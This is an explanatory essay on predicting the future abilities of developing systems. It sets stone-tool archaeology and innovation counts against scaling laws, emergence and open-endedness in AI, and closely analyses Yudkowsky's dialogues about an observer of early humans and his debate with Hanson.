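# Predicting what a developing system will become: evolution, open-endedness and machine learning

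## What is an observer of a developing system trying to predict?

Many systems gain new abilities over time. Lineages of animals do so over millions of years, human societies over centuries, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems over months. An observer trying to predict what such a system will become uses what it has done so far to infer what it, or its successors, will be able to do later. Biologists, archaeologists and AI forecasters all face some version of this problem.

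Stone tools are a simple case. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,290 stone artifacts from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya, about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. Sharp flakes and fragments make up 79% to 94% of the finds in each layer. The makers chose fine-grained rock that breaks predictably, and they knew something about the angle at which to strike it. Their methods stayed much the same for roughly 300,000 years, while the local climate became drier and less stable.

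If a visitor saw these tools and nothing later, and had to predict what the makers' descendants would build, the obvious answer would be more flakes. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, drew on 91 dated African sites and found no gap in time large enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill. Cores worked on both faces, a real change of method, appear only about 1.8 million years ago. A forecast of "more flakes" made at the time of Namorotukunan's youngest layer would therefore have held for some 600,000 years, but it would have failed as a forecast of everything the descendants would ever make.

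People argue from such cases that a system's present limits, or its present rate of progress, are a poor guide to what it will eventually be able to do. An observer of early humans had no precedent for cities or nuclear weapons, yet humans went on to build both. Observers of AI may be in the same position. *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents the argument as a dialogue about early humans. But the observer could also have expected progress too soon. Someone who saw how carefully early humans chose rock and predicted metalworking within a thousand years would have been wrong by more than two million years.

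### Four predictions in one question

The question "What will it become?" is too vague for anyone to score an answer to it. An observer may be predicting whether any new ability will appear, which ability it will be, when it will appear, or how good it will be. The observer can get one of these right and the rest wrong.

The visitor might reason that creatures who choose their materials and pass on a skill will some day make something other than flakes. The visitor can predict that a new ability will appear without knowing what it will be. Predicting which ability will appear is harder, because the observer has to describe something nobody has seen yet. Wolfram gives an example in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* Human-like language, which builds sentences out of parts, seems to be impossible with the 100 million or so neurons he credits to a cat, but possible with the roughly 100 billion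 of a human brain. He then asks what 100 trillion would allow. An observer who knew only cats could well have predicted that a larger brain would do more without predicting language.

Something similar happened to people building the technology. In 2015 Blaise Agüera y Arcas led a team at Google working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard. In an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, he agreed that essentially nobody working on the problem, himself included, believed it would ever lead to general intelligence. Six years later, his conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model, shocked him. This is one person's recollection, and whether LaMDA was generally intelligent is debatable. Still, it shows that people can know a system's current task well without foreseeing which other abilities will develop from it.

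Predicting when a change will happen requires knowing its rate as well as its direction. Even a visitor who had foreseen two-sided cores could have been wrong by half a million years about when they would appear. How good an ability will be depends on the standard the observer sets, such as how often the system must succeed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that the most capable systems in the evaluations they reviewed succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours. They succeeded four times out of five only on much simpler tasks of about 25 minutes.

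Each detail an observer adds to a prediction makes it more useful but less likely to be true. An ability cannot be more likely to arrive by a given date and at a given standard than to arrive at all. A missed date therefore does not refute the claim that the ability will arrive. A forecaster who predicts only that something surprising will eventually happen is almost certain to be right, and so deserves little credit when it does.

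### Ability and observed performance

A system's ability, or capability, is what it can do under suitable conditions, while its performance is what somebody has seen it do. Observers have to infer ability from performance, and even careful observers can infer wrongly.

In the middle layer at Namorotukunan, Braun and colleagues found animal bones with butchery marks, which show that the toolmakers used stone edges to get at meat or marrow. Bone survived badly in the layers above and below, so the lack of clear marks there is weak evidence that the makers of those tools did not butcher animals. They may have had the ability all along, and the ground may have destroyed the traces.

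An observer can run tests on an AI system, but its performance still depends on the conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that a model that solves a mathematics problem may fail when the problem includes an irrelevant sentence. Many models also do better when they have more computing power to work through a problem before answering. A poor score may therefore mean that the tester asked in the wrong way or allowed too little computation. A good score can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data.

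A success that owes nothing to luck or memory shows that a system has an ability, but a failure shows only that the system did not succeed under those conditions. Bengio and colleagues point out how difficult it is to prove with high confidence that an AI system cannot perform a given task. This makes it hard to tell when an ability first appeared, since an apparently new ability may be an old one that nobody had found the right way to test.

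### How the systems change

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some inherited differences lead their carriers to leave more offspring than others do. Those differences become more common. In the example given in *An Alien God*, genes that build foxes able to catch rabbits become more frequent among foxes, while genes that build rabbits able to escape become more frequent among rabbits. No one directs either change. *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (Dennett, 2009) takes up a nineteenth-century critic's description of the idea that a perfect and beautiful machine can come into being without anyone knowing how to make it. An observer of evolution can consult only the organisms as they are and the record of how they have changed, because there is no plan.

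A neural network is a computer program that consists of many simple connected units, arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, a number that engineers call a weight or parameter, and large networks have billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A language model in its first long stage of training receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word or piece of a word). The loss is a measure of how badly it did. For one word the usual formula is

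loss = −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If *p* was 1/4, the loss is about 1.39; if *p* was 1/2, it is 0.69; if the model was certain and correct, it is zero. The training program averages the loss over many words and works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that average. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

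new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss).

Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, a vast number of times. This uses computing power, which researchers often call "compute" and count in arithmetic operations. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Throughout it, gradient descent adjusts the model only to predict text better. Any ability to translate or write computer code develops because it helps the model predict text. Developers aim at particular abilities more directly in later stages.

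A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of several training runs of different sizes. They train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and look for a curve that passes close to all the points. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*b*,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power, and *E*, *A* and *b* are constants that the researchers obtain from the fit. *E* is a floor that more computing does not remove. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the rest shrinks. Take *b* = 0.05, purely for illustration: ten times the computing power then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Researchers can put the planned size of a much larger model into the formula and read off its expected loss before they build it.

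To extrapolate is to extend a pattern in past data to a time or scale that nobody has yet observed. This works as long as the pattern continues. A trend break is a change in the rate or kind of progress that the earlier pattern did not contain, and a formula fitted to earlier points does not indicate that one is coming. Despite its name, a scaling law is a regularity in past measurements, and how far it can be trusted beyond them depends on how well earlier extrapolations of the same kind turned out.

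### Smooth totals and abrupt parts

Loss is a single number that summarizes a model's overall performance. In biology, fitness similarly summarizes how well an organism survives and reproduces compared with its rivals. Aggregate measures like these are often easier to forecast than the things that contribute to them.

A grid operator can forecast a city's electricity demand at half past seven on a weekday morning quite well, but can't use that forecast to predict when a particular kettle will go on. Each kettle's power use jumps from nothing to a couple of kilowatts when someone switches it on. Hundreds of thousands of households do this at slightly different times, so total demand climbs fairly smoothly.

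A model can gain an ability with almost no change in its average loss. If one word in every 10,000 of a text is the answer to a sum, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/100 has a loss of about 4.6 on those words. If it then masters arithmetic, its loss on them falls to zero, but its average loss over the whole text falls by less than 0.0005, which is too little to see on a chart. An observer could therefore use a scaling law to predict average loss accurately to the second decimal place and still not know whether the next model will be able to add.

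An aggregate score can also hide uneven abilities at a single moment. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing AI on one line from less to more intelligent, because it is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. Averaging the two scores would hide that gap. A steady fall in loss is still good evidence that something is improving, but it is much weaker evidence about what is improving.

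### Emergence and open-endedness

A property is emergent in the weak sense if it was not evident from a system's parts or its earlier stages. An emergent capability is an ability that appears only at later or larger stages, without this having been evident beforehand. Wolfram's contrast between cats and humans fits this description, at least for an observer who knows only how many neurons each animal has. Philosophers also discuss a strong sense, in which the parts and their arrangement do not determine the new property even in principle, but forecasting does not depend on whether strong emergence exists.

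Weak emergence depends partly on the observer. An ability that surprises one observer might not surprise another who can measure a precursor, a change inside the system that comes before the ability and can serve as a warning of it. Researchers disagree about whether language models really gain abilities without warning, and some of the disagreement depends on what they choose to measure.

An open-ended system, informally, is one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The term comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate the processes of living systems in software, machines or chemistry. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe open-endedness as the ongoing creative production of novelty. Their main example is the living world, but they add that the process need not be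 biological or even evolutionary. Novelty alone does not make a system open-ended. A machine that prints random digits will keep producing sequences that nobody has seen before, but a reader soon has nothing left to learn from them. Similarly, Packard and colleagues discuss a simple computer model by Hintze that keeps generating different entities that are statistically very much alike. Researchers have formalized versions of the informal definition, but no single definition of open-endedness is generally accepted.

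*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects several competing definitions of open-endedness and finds no agreed way to measure it. The paper also describes a more modest approach by Dolson and colleagues, who asked in 2015 what would count as evidence that a system is not open-ended. Signs include a population that no longer changes, an absence of novelty and a failure to become more complex. An observer can check for these without agreeing on a definition, though a system that shows none of them today could still stop producing novelty later.

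Open-endedness matters most for predicting which ability will appear. Packard and colleagues point out that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of things they specified in advance. The visitor at Namorotukunan could count flakes and cores in three layers and extrapolate both counts with some confidence, but would have had no category for a copper axe.

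## How does the argument from an observer of early humans run?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has twice written the argument as fiction. *Surprised by Brains*, from November 2008, is a short dialogue from a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In October 2025 Yudkowsky published a second dialogue, of about 23,000 words. It opens with a debate about what humans can do, and most of the rest is about what they would want.

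In the 2008 dialogue, Believer and Skeptic have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never come across an intelligence other than their own, which the reader has to ignore. The only process they know that produces complicated working machinery is natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years to make each new piece. Believer predicts that humans, now that they have language, will build on one another's ideas and produce such machinery within centuries. Skeptic had supposed that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, but Believer has in mind something like a thousand times faster.

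The speakers in the 2025 dialogue are Klurl and Trapaucius, two very long-lived machines who design space stations. Trapaucius once seeded a planet with a simple self-copying chemical to find out whether creatures of flesh could arise without a designer. On his last visit, 20,000 years before the conversation, he found some of these creatures chipping handaxes and hunting with bows and arrows. Klurl is alarmed and wants to go back at once. Trapaucius answers that only a nuclear explosion could damage his ship, and that the creatures could not possibly have built a nuclear weapon in so short a time. When the two arrive, the planet has thousands of nuclear weapons.

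### What the sceptics infer

Skeptic first appeals to the lack of precedent. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything like a cell, so Skeptic sees no reason to expect it of these ones. Believer replies that anything new lacks a precedent, and that the first replicator, a molecule that could copy itself, was just as new. Klurl gives Trapaucius a subtler reply, that whether an event has a precedent depends on how broadly the observer defines the class of similar cases. No creature of flesh has ever built a reactor, but minds have often overcome obstacles, and these creatures may have minds.

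This weakens the appeal to precedent, but an observer can use the same freedom to find a precedent for almost anything. One reader of the 2025 dialogue asked why Klurl should single out sharpened rocks as a warning sign when evolution has also produced beaver dams, spider webs and birds' nests. Another answered that no other animal seems to sharpen rocks on purpose. That difference is real, but its importance is much easier to see once one knows what the rock-sharpeners' descendants did.

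Trapaucius next argues from the creatures' slow progress in the past. The recording devices he left on a nearby moon show that they took a million years to go from using fire to using bows. Another 20,000 years is only 2% of that, and he thinks one should extrapolate in a straight line unless there is a reason not to. Klurl objects that this assumes the future rate will match the past one. He points out that the creatures have recently begun to decorate their tools, which may mean that they have crossed some threshold. Trapaucius replies, reasonably, that slow and steady progress always includes some novelty that a worried observer can call a sign of a threshold.

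Klurl then describes how progress could speed up. Machine children gain the power to rewrite their own minds at adolescence. Trapaucius points out that humans cannot do this, but Klurl thinks a species could manage a slower version by handing down logic, mathematics and ways of testing ideas. In *Surprised by Brains*, Believer makes a related point about why thought might outpace natural selection. Skeptic assumes that finding out whether a design works takes millions of real trials. Believer replies that a brain can use abstraction to learn from one trial about designs that nobody has tried. For example, an engineer who has watched one thin beam snap does not need to build every other thin beam.

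A lack of tools is a weaker reason for doubt. Skeptic asks how brains could make anything complicated without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Believer can only reply that brains will think of a way, and Skeptic complains that this treats them as magic fairy dust. The complaint is fair, because the same reply could be given to any objection, including a correct one.

Klurl does better because he describes how the obstacles might be overcome. Trapaucius argues that human hands would shred before they could spin a centrifuge fast enough to separate uranium for a bomb, and that human bodies could not supply the energy. Klurl answers that people can build a centrifuge out of other things and get energy by burning fuel or collecting sunlight. Trapaucius adds that nobody would live long enough to learn all the skills involved. Klurl suggests that each worker could understand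 only the neighbouring parts of the job, and that markets could coordinate the workers without a central plan. These replies work because each obstacle is a lack of equipment, time or knowledge, but they would not help against an obstacle that followed from a law of physics.

### Failing a test that the observer finds easy

Trapaucius has also run experiments. He showed one of the creatures examples of 64-bit multiplication for as long as it lived, with strong incentives to learn, and it never managed to multiply two such numbers. A 64-bit number can have up to 20 digits, and a machine like Trapaucius multiplies such numbers without effort. He finds it absurd that anyone could build a nuclear weapon without this ability. Klurl replies that he knows of no step in building a nuclear weapon that requires the maker to multiply such numbers without outside help.

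The test measured performance under one set of conditions. With pencil and paper, a patient schoolchild can multiply two 20-digit numbers by working out 400 single-digit products and adding them up. Later in the story, the machines abduct a woman and ask her for 892 times 907, and she says she would need pen and paper. Trapaucius takes this as further evidence of how limited humans are, even though he already knows about the missiles.

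Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why such a failure is weak evidence. They call an intelligence familiar if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses resembles the typical human one, and strange if it does not. Their main example is programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet the program gives it a ridiculous label. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to features of the altered pictures that people cannot see. The error therefore shows that the program reaches its answers differently from a person, and is weak support for critics' conclusion that it never understood what it was labelling. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this proves that they lack general intelligence.

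On this view, a human observer of AI, like Trapaucius, tends to treat whatever comes easily to the observer as the minimum for any intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about AI's successes. A high score on an IQ test may go along with other abilities in humans, but this doesn't guarantee that it does in a machine.

A failed test can still be informative. A creature that forgot everything overnight and could keep no records would have little chance of building a reactor. An observer needs to know whether the later ability depends on the missing one and whether a tool or a colleague could make up for it, but Trapaucius asks neither question about multiplication.

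### Why not chimpanzees?

Skeptic's best argument is that if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good. Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, and that most of the evolution that produced human brains also produced theirs. Believer replies that ideas will accumulate rather than brains, and that chimpanzees will not keep up. Asked why, Believer says "Good question" and offers half a dozen guesses, including a critical threshold and something like compound interest on learning during childhood.

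*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the dialogue with a follow-up in which Yudkowsky gives a fuller answer. He suggests a cascade, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Better modelling of other individuals might have led to better modelling of oneself, then to language, then to politics, and so to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. Natural selection need not have sped up at any point. The human line, unlike the chimpanzee line, happened to take a first step that led to others. Yudkowsky admits that fossils can hardly show what happened in what order. He also says that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult, and that he has a sample size of one.

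He illustrates a related possibility with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further atoms that split because one atom has split. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. During the test, the team drew out a control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches. With *k* now at 1.0006, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times.

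Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the pen to level off again. So two almost identical systems can behave quite differently, and a 5% difference in genes need not mean a 5% difference in what a species achieves. But Fermi was not surprised, because he had calculated beforehand that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. An observer with a good theory can thus predict a change that someone relying on the trend would miss. Believer has no such theory and could not have said in advance which ape was close to a threshold.

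Hanson has another explanation for why chimpanzees fell behind humans. In a comment reprinted with the dialogue, he points out that species hardly exchange genes, so chimpanzees could not acquire the crucial changes to early humans' brains. People, by contrast, can copy each other's inventions, which has limited the lead of whoever invents something first. An observer predicting whether one system will leave its near relatives behind should therefore consider how easily they can copy it as well as how similar they are.

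### Believer's guesses

Believer tries hard to be bold but still underestimates human progress. About halfway through the dialogue, Believer predicts that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains may be able to design a complete machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Engineers now design cars with many thousands of parts in a few years, using brains much like those of Stone Age hunters. Believer also guesses that as little as a million years might pass between the first exact and lasting way of storing information and the first machine as complicated as a cell. Writing is about 5,000 years old. Whether any existing machine is as complicated as a cell depends on how one measures complexity, but a million years already looks like more than enough time.

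When pressed for a number, Believer gives a 10% chance that a brain the size of a planet could produce a complex new design in a day. That guess is still untested and may be far too low or far too high. Yudkowsky also chose all these figures knowing how human history had gone. They illustrate how the past can limit someone's guesses, but they are not evidence of how real forecasters behave.

### Sixty trillion steps

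Late in their debate, Trapaucius mentions a fact that he expects to settle it. The working parts of a human brain run at one ten-millionth of the speed of a machine's. Seen by a machine, humans are almost statues. Klurl takes a moment to think about this and then does a calculation. It implies a human rate of about 100 steps a second:

20,000 years × 31.6 million seconds a year ≈ 630 billion seconds

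630 billion seconds × 100 steps a second ≈ 63 trillion steps

Klurl rounds this to 60 trillion. These are steps in sequence, so each can make use of the one before. He estimates that 60 trillion should be more than enough to work out all the science and engineering behind a nuclear weapon, starting from nothing. (The dialogue also equates the 20,000 years to three months of machine thought. Dividing by ten million gives about 17 hours, but Klurl's sum does not depend on this.)

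He adds that the news changes how he interprets the past. The million years between fire and the bow had seemed to him like an enormous amount of thought for a small result. If humans think slowly, they did much less thinking in that time, and must have made more progress with each thought than he had supposed.

This second point helps him less than it seems to. At 100 steps a second, the million years contained about 3,200 trillion steps, fifty times as many as the 20,000 years. The ratio would be the same at any other speed, so an observer who extrapolates from the humans' own past can ignore how fast they think. Their speed matters to someone who, like Klurl, starts from how much thinking a task requires.

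Trapaucius replies that humans waste most of their steps, and Klurl has no figure for how many. Death also interrupts the chain of thought. A 60-year life contains about 190 billion steps, so the 20,000 years amount to about 330 successive lives, each starting from whatever the previous ones passed on. On the other hand, Klurl undercounts by including little more than a single line of thought when a whole species was thinking at once. His calculation is enough to answer the claim that humans had no time to invent a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't show whether they would spend the time on physics.

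### The argument in premises

Without the characters, the argument has five premises:

1. An observer of early humans could have known only what they and earlier creatures had done.
2. That record contained no precedent for cities or nuclear weapons. It showed slow progress, missing tools and failures at tasks that the observer might find easy.
3. The descendants of those humans built cities and nuclear weapons anyway.
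4. A record of this kind can therefore come before very large gains in ability.
5. The record of some other developing system is of the same kind.

The weak conclusion is that the other system's record does not, by itself, rule out very large gains. The strong conclusion, that an observer should expect such gains, requires a sixth premise, which is that very large gains usually follow a record of this kind.

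The weak form is sound if its premises are true. Trapaucius believes he has proofs of impossibility, and a single counterexample refutes a rule that has no exceptions. Nobody disputes the third premise. The second depends on archaeology, since a careful observer might have had more to go on than a few stone tools. But the words "by itself" limit the conclusion, because an observer who understands how a system works may know things about its future that can't be learned from its record. For example, a pocket calculator fits the pattern because it has never spoken French and has made no progress towards doing so, yet anyone who knows that its program is fixed can rule out French conversation.

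Ruling nothing out is also different from making a forecast. When the two machines find the planet full of radio signals, Klurl claims a point. Trapaucius complains, correctly, that Klurl never said exactly what they would find. Klurl accepts this and says he argued only against excluding the possibility. When Trapaucius learns of the nuclear missiles, he decides that his own general prediction still holds, because the missiles cannot take his ship by surprise. The two had not agreed beforehand on what would count as being wrong, so both can leave the argument satisfied.

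The weak conclusion may still justify a precaution. Klurl keeps the ship's defences running, although this uses resources, and quotes a proverb among his kind against taking occasional small risks. This is sensible for someone who expects to live for hundreds of millions of years, because taking a 1% risk of disaster a hundred times has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Klurl is right about what humans could build, but his precaution turns out to be unnecessary. At the end of the story, we learn that the humans could never have seriously harmed the machines, for reasons that neither machine knew.

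The strong form fails as it stands, because the sixth premise rests on one case that Yudkowsky picked for its outcome. Chimpanzees have a similar record and have built no cities. The history of early humans also counts against the strong form. About 120 periods of 20,000 years have passed since people made the youngest of the stone tools at Namorotukunan. If brains ran at about the same speed throughout, each period contained Klurl's 60 trillion steps. An observer who predicted in every period that humans would have nuclear weapons by its end would have been wrong more than a hundred times before being right.

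In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Hanson offers a more recent case in which a Believer would have been disappointed. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that the team would take over the world, but Hanson thinks this was the ideal setting for rapid self-improvement to carry a small group far ahead, if that were ever going to happen. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He counts at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

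Yudkowsky answers that the outcome depends on how strongly and quickly each gain feeds into the next, and that this explains why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. This is a better sixth premise than the original because an observer could look for such feedback. But an argument that uses it has to show that a particular system improves in this way, instead of relying on handaxes, and whether AI does so is a separate question.

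### Objections from readers

One reader of *Surprised by Brains* called it a "brilliant parable on behalf of possibility" but said it had no bearing on probability. Another asked how it was more than a surface analogy. Someone replied that it was indeed a surface analogy, and that if it proved anything, the debate would already have been over. A commenter writing as the dialogue's author said the aim was to avoid absurdity bias, the tendency to think a claim improbable because it sounds absurd, as the idea of intelligence would have before any existed.

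This aim requires only the weak form of the argument. Readers who know that early humans' descendants built cities can see that Skeptic's confidence was misplaced, and may then be more suspicious of their own confidence in similar cases. But rejecting a bad reason for a low probability doesn't give an observer a reason for a high one. Many claims sound absurd because they are false. Inventors have announced perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and people who dismissed them without checking the details were right every time.

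Readers of the 2025 dialogue disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's argument was fair. Klurl suggests that humans might use markets and divide up their labour, and later that they might feel "love" and "respect" instead of a machine's deference to its maker. All of this turns out to be true. One reader complained that Klurl had not justified these guesses and that the story made them look well reasoned. Another replied that Klurl offers them only as examples of what Trapaucius has failed to rule out. On this view, Yudkowsky had to use real examples because readers could have doubted that invented ones were possible.

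That is a good defence of the weak form. The same reader granted that the coincidence might lead some people to think the future is more predictable than it is. The story has only one planet, and its inhabitants succeed. Another participant in the discussion suggested that if Trapaucius had seeded many Earths, very few might have produced a technological civilisation. Human history cannot settle this, because anyone able to look back on such a history belongs to a species that did produce one.

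The reader who complained about fairness included a parody. Two characters are waiting for a machine to display a random number, and one worries that it will be 8,888,888,888. The other has run many such machines and has never seen that number. This is a sensible reason for doubt, but the doubter's arguments get steadily worse, ending with the claim that the number must be exactly 147. Then the machine displays 8,888,888,888. The reader argued that a writer can make any claim look good by taking a real event that somebody would have thought unlikely, giving the doubts to a fool, and revealing at the end that the event took place.

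As the parody shows, refuting bad arguments against an outcome does not make the outcome likely. If all ten-digit displays are equally probable, the chance of any particular one is one in ten billion, however foolish the doubter's arguments. But the parody does less to weaken the claim that Trapaucius was too sure of himself. The doubter in the parody has watched many similar machines, which gives good grounds for a tiny probability apart from any foolish arguments, while Trapaucius had watched only one planet.

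## What did the record of early humans give an observer to go on?

The dialogues leave out most of the evidence about early humans, much of which archaeologists can now date. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the African record of the hominins, which are humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists 103 innovations of the Old Stone Age and dates each one from when archaeologists begin to find it consistently, ignoring earlier isolated examples.

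In the table below, the dates for stone tools come from Key, and those for ornaments and bows come from Colagè and d'Errico. The date for fire comes from Phelan's *Humans Were Using Fire Long Before Scientists Thought Possible, Study Says* (2026). The farming entry comes from the archaeologist Richard Klein, as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006). The brain volumes and the date for metals are rounded textbook figures, and individual brains varied widely in volume.

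| Years ago | What appears | How uncertain the date is | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Flaked stone at Lomekwi, Kenya | True start perhaps 3.9 million | 450 cm³ |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools: simple flakes struck from a core | True start perhaps 3.15–3.44 million | 450–650 cm³ |
| 1.76 million | Acheulean tools: handaxes worked on both faces | True start perhaps 1.82 million | 800 cm³ |
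| 1.79–1.07 million | Use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa | Key calls fire use certain only from 780,000; Colagè and d'Errico date fire-making to 400,000 | 800–900 cm³ |
| 400,000–280,000 | Levallois tools: a core shaped in advance to give a planned flake | Related methods for large flakes about 900,000 | 1,200 cm³ |
| 140,000 | Ornaments | Fully shaped beads only from 50,000 | 1,350 cm³ |
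| 65,000 | Bows and arrows | Bone arrow points perhaps 70,000 | 1,350 cm³ |
| 11,000 | Farming | Much later in many regions | 1,350 cm³ |
| 7,000 | Smelted copper | People hammered natural copper earlier; iron became common about 3,000 | 1,350 cm³ |

The "true start" figures are statistical estimates of how much older the first site was, based on the spacing of known sites. For flaked stone, the method adds almost 600,000 years. Choosing between a first example and a consistent pattern can change a date even more. Key puts barbed bone points at 800,000 years ago, while Colagè and d'Errico put them at 95,000.

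Wood and bone are harder to find than stone. *430,000-year-old wooden tools excavated in Greece are the oldest ever found* (Irish Times, 2026) describes a digging stick from Greece and two interlocking logs, about 476,000 years old, from Kalambo Falls in Zambia. It also describes a 500,000-year-old hammer of elephant or mammoth bone, which archaeologists dug up in southern England in the 1990s and only recently recognised as a hammer. An observer at the time would have seen far more than archaeologists can, including wooden tools, ropes if there were any, and how people taught their children, but would not have known which details would matter.

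### Two forecasts from 20,000 years ago

Suppose an observer 20,000 years ago has Colagè and d'Errico's list of innovations up to that date. Of the 103 innovations on the full list, 99 have already appeared. Seven were there at the start of the record, 3.3 million years ago, and 92 have come since. The observer wants to know how many more to expect in the next 20,000 years.

In ordinary time, this is a simple average:

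3,280,000 years ÷ 92 innovations ≈ 36,000 years per innovation

20,000 years ÷ 36,000 years ≈ 0.6 innovations

So the observer would expect one more innovation at most, and a way of life much like the present one.

A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago is as long as the step from 100,000 to 50,000. The list below groups the same innovations into periods of equal length on this scale. An innovation that falls exactly on a boundary goes into the later period.

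| Years ago | New innovations | Average wait for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2–1.6 million | 5 | 320,000 years |
| 1.6 million–800,000 | 4 | 200,000 years |
| 800,000–400,000 | 9 | 44,000 years |
| 400,000–200,000 | 15 | 13,000 years |
| 200,000–100,000 | 11 | 9,000 years |
| 100,000–50,000 | 25 | 2,000 years |
| 50,000–25,000 | 22 | 1,100 years |

The average wait shrinks by a factor of almost 300, but the number of innovations in each step stays between 4 and 25, so the logarithmic scale describes the record much better. Between 3.3 million and 20,000 years ago, the time before present halves 7.4 times, with about 12.5 innovations per halving. At that rate, three more halvings, to 2,500 years ago, would bring about 37 new innovations. The ordinary average predicts about half an innovation for the same period. The gap between the two forecasts grows without limit as the date approaches today,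 because the remaining time can always be halved again.

The observer should be suspicious of that last result, because the steps in the table count back from today, a date with no significance for somebody living 20,000 years ago. The observer's own date can't be the zero point either, since a logarithmic scale never gets past its zero point. Recalculating with a zero point 20,000 years after our time gives a forecast of about 14 innovations for the 20,000 years up to our time. A zero point a million years after our time gives between one and two. The record counts against the second choice, which implies that the pace had only about quadrupled since the first toolmakers. But the observer can't use the record to distinguish the first choice from a zero point today, even though that would make the forecast infinite.

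Neither forecast is accurate at first. By 10,000 years ago, the ordinary average predicts 0.3 innovations and the logarithmic one, counted from today, predicts 12.5, while the list has two, harpoons and cemeteries. We can't use the list to compare the forecasts after that, because it covers the Old Stone Age and leaves out farming and metals. Innovation had also slowed, from 19 entries on the list between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago to only two in the next 15,000 years, so an observer who trusted the most recent trend might have decided that progress was coming to an end.

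The counts depend on choices made by modern researchers, and Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that a list made two decades earlier would have looked quite different. To test whether poor preservation had distorted the order of the dates, they scored each innovation on how well it survives and how easily archaeologists can recognise it. These scores correlated only very weakly with age, from −0.03 to −0.12. This suggests that preservation did not greatly distort the order of the innovations on the list, but the list could not include innovations that left no trace.

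Even a perfect count would combine unlike things. *Complexity and technological evolution* makes a similar point about a study of eleven academic fields, which found that the number of outstanding contributions grew exponentially over time. This growth did not show that the contributions were becoming more complex.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) investigated when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could invent it alone. They collected descriptions of how toolmakers worked over the last 3.3 million years and counted the distinct steps in each method, a measure that allows a fairer comparison between periods.

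As a baseline for their step counts, Paige and Perreault used tools made by apes and monkeys, tools made by people with no experience of working stone, and experiments in which stones were struck at random. These usually took between one and six steps. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that hominin tools took only two to four steps until about 1.8 million years ago. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

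For more than 2.5 million years, an observer using this measure would have seen almost nothing that a beginner could not do. Even the handaxe hardly rises above the baseline, although it looks like a great advance. After 600,000 years ago, the most complex methods rose well above it, while the simplest still took five steps. To notice this change, an observer would have had to watch the tools that were hardest to make, because the typical tool could have stayed simple.

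The date is a minimum age for cumulative culture as a whole. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures might have become cumulative earlier and left no trace. An observer present at the time could have counted the steps in making these too, and might have had more warning.

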